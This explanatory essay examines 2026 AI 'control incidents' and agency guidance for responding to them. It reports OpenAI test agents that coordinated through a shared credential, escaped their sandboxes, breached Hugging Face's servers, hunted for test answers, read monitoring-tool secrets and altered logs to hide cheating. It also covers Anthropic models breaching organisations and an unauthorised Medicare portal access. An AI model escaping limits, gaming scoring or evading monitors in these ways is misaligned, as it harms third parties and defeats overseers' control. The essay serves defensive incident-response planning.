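In October 2026, three US agencies gave this kind of event an official definition. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order requires the term.)

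Of the four causes, pursuing a task past a limit clearly meets the definition. Misunderstanding a task can meet it too, because the definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent. An ordinary search under a mistaken grant is a doubtful case, since the agent didn't bypass any control and at most broke an unwritten policy. The planted note falls outside the definition because an attacker instructed the agent.

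A harder case combines two causes. The attacker uses the planted note to ask for the customer records, the database denies access, and the agent then searches the company's files for another token, which the attacker never mentioned. It makes more sense to count the search as uninstructed and record the event as both an attack and a control incident. Ana has to block the note and find out why the agent searched for a token. A footnote in the document treats actions "resulting from" prompt injection as instructed, which could cover the search. But if an instruction covers every step an agent chooses towards a goal, an operator who sets a goal has also instructed every step, and hardly any breach would count as a control incident.

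### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

OpenAI (2026) says it meant the agents to use the network only to install software packages from an internal package store. Each run had its own isolated environment, but many runs shared one credential for the store, as OpenAI explained in its August technical report. Agents could use that credential to leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw, and they used the files as a message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and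 that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

By exploiting flaws, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories in search of the answers to the test.

This was mainly a case of agents pursuing a task past a limit. According to Shivam's summary of findings by the research organisation METR, many agents thought their tasks were impossible and looked for ways around the scoring. OpenAI reports that some also tried to hide their cheating by altering their outputs or message logs, so a misunderstanding is unlikely in those cases. Others acted on assignments from fellow agents. If a fellow agent counted as an adversarial source, these actions would be "instructed" and most of the attack would fall outside the definition.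 Judging the agents as a group avoids this, since nobody outside the group told them to attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, from its own records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals from the intrusion. The company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and published its findings on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they first got into the production servers.

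OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| **26 May** | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network. On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| **5 July** | After an outage, responders find an unauthorised administrator account in the package store. They take the store offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
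| **7 July** | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| **8 July** | Agents reach the internet again |
| **19 July, 12:03** | The monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related requests involving the store's roles |
| **19 July, 14:43** | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| **19 July, 17:37** | Responders begin stopping the active runs |

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first sighting, and agents were still running five and a half hours after the alert. More logging would not have been enough, because people looked at the evidence on 27 June and let the test continue. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the messages mattered.

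OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company tested the system on an incident whose details it already knew. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

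### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The models were supposed to have no internet access. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected, even though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and operational failures.

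This explanation is more convincing than Amazon's similar one for Kiro, because the models had false information about where they were. If the test told a model to break into whatever it found, the operator had instructed the attack and was wrong only about which organisations the model would breach, so it wasn't a control incident. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which could describe the same event.

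### The Medicare portal and the length of delays

OpenAI's agents also accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation during training or evaluation. This happened on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI became aware of the access sometime between 1 August (day 44) and 31 August (day 74), and told the government 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring could shorten only the time it takes to discover the access. To shorten the delay in reporting it, a laboratory needs to decide in advance who will contact an affected organisation and how soon.

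The wait also leaves less time to retrieve evidence from the logs. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's column. Such an organisation would have deleted its entries for 18 June on 16 September, six days after the notification.

| Incident | Start | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face** | 11 July | Hugging Face publishes its findings | 5 days |
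| **The same breach** | 11 July | OpenAI finds the link to its agents | 9 days |
| **False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police** | 18 July | Anthropic detects it | 72 days |
| **OpenAI's agents in the Medicare portal** | 18 June | OpenAI tells the government | 84 days |
| **Google's Gemini at three companies** | May | Google confirms the breach | about 4 months |

These delays end at different points, so readers can't use the table to rank the laboratories. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, at least three months passed between the earliest case and the disclosure. TechRadar's column omits which records revealed those cases or the Medicare access, so it leaves unclear whether better logs would have helped.

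Hugging Face detected its incident fastest, using logs from its own systems. Its task was also easier, because thousands of actions over a weekend are more noticeable than one message to the police. The true average delay is probably longer than the known cases suggest, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found. The column counts about 30 incidents that laboratories disclosed between July and October, and estimates the real number at over 80. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the laboratories' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer.

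### What the agencies recommend

The key practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The agencies recommend least-privilege access to information, systems and tools. They also tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The booking company should therefore test what the on-call agent can actually reach, because the access list shows only what somebody intended the agent to reach.

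Single-use infrastructure means giving each task a fresh environment and discarding it afterwards. If the on-call agent worked this way, it couldn't leave a token or a note for its next run. OpenAI's agents already had separate environments, but the package store connected them and outlasted them all. On 19 July, agents in one run regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the store. The agencies therefore also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. Discarding an environment can destroy the logs needed as evidence, so the company should copy them somewhere safe first.

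A network allowlist names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others. The on-call agent needs perhaps three: the database, the log store and the reminder service. The agencies advise sending any traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway. The gateway itself has to be secure. The agents got out through OpenAI's package store, which was one of the few permitted routes.

The National Law Review lists four layers of monitoring in the practices: the model, the harness, the host (the machine the agent runs on) and the network. Agents shouldn't be able to interfere with the monitors or their logs. The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to Johnson. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that laboratories depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

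### Whether the monitoring list leaves out identity

TechRadar's column criticises this list for omitting identity, meaning the accounts, OAuth grants and tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. The author values identity logs because the agent can't write them. The author, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, may have a commercial interest in the answer.

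The events of 19 July support the criticism, since unusual identity-related requests triggered the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. People with other interests have raised similar concerns with NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May asked for stronger control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. They also warned that conventional identity monitoring can miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, so adding that monitoring to the list wouldn't be enough.

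The omission is also narrower than the column suggests. The practices call for least privilege and revoking credentials after an incident, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. An organisation that followed all of this would still have no explicit instruction to monitor how its agents' tokens are used day to day. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering changes to its log-management guidance for AI, which may fill part of the gap.

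The column's other complaint is that the definition of a control incident excludes breaches in which an agent obeys a planted note. The agencies had a reason to distinguish between agents that depart from their instructions and agents that follow instructions from the wrong person. The booking company needs a response plan for both.

### Would correct permissions have prevented these events?

One view is that each laboratory gave its agents access they didn't need, and that correct permissions would have stopped them. Anthropic's case fits this view well, because test machines without an internet connection could not have reached the three organisations. At OpenAI, agents that only needed to fetch packages held a credential that also let them leave messages.

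The opposing view is that permissions will always contain errors and that a capable agent will find them. OpenAI's attempted repair supports this view. By 6 July, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the store. Agents reached the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. They used a different, previously unknown flaw, so somebody could have checked every permission that week and found nothing wrong.

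The disagreement partly depends on what "correct" means. If it includes having no flaws in the software that enforces the permissions, then correct permissions would have prevented the breach, but no company can achieve that. Even simple mistakes add up. If a company has 1,000 permissions and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Employees might never come across the mistake, but an agent that has run out of permitted ways to finish its task is more likely to find it. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others.

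OpenAI similarly calls least privilege "as vital as ever" but says no single control is fully reliable, and recommends using several independent ones. If three controls each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But failures can easily be related. On 19 July, agents read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool after a break-in at one service gave them access.

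According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the harness and instructions of its public product. This suggests that an ordinary on-call agent is much less likely to behave this way than a model with its safeguards off that has been told to break into systems. However, the figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and even rare failures can be serious.

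The second view is more accurate for highly capable agents, but it makes least privilege more important. An agent that gets past one limit can do only what the next one allows, so every unneeded permission behind the first limit adds to the damage it could do. Ana should correct the on-call agent's row, then assume that one entry is still wrong and ask what the agent could reach through it. If it could reach every patient's record, she should move the records to a network the agent can't contact and set the database to alert someone other than the agent when it receives an unexpected token.
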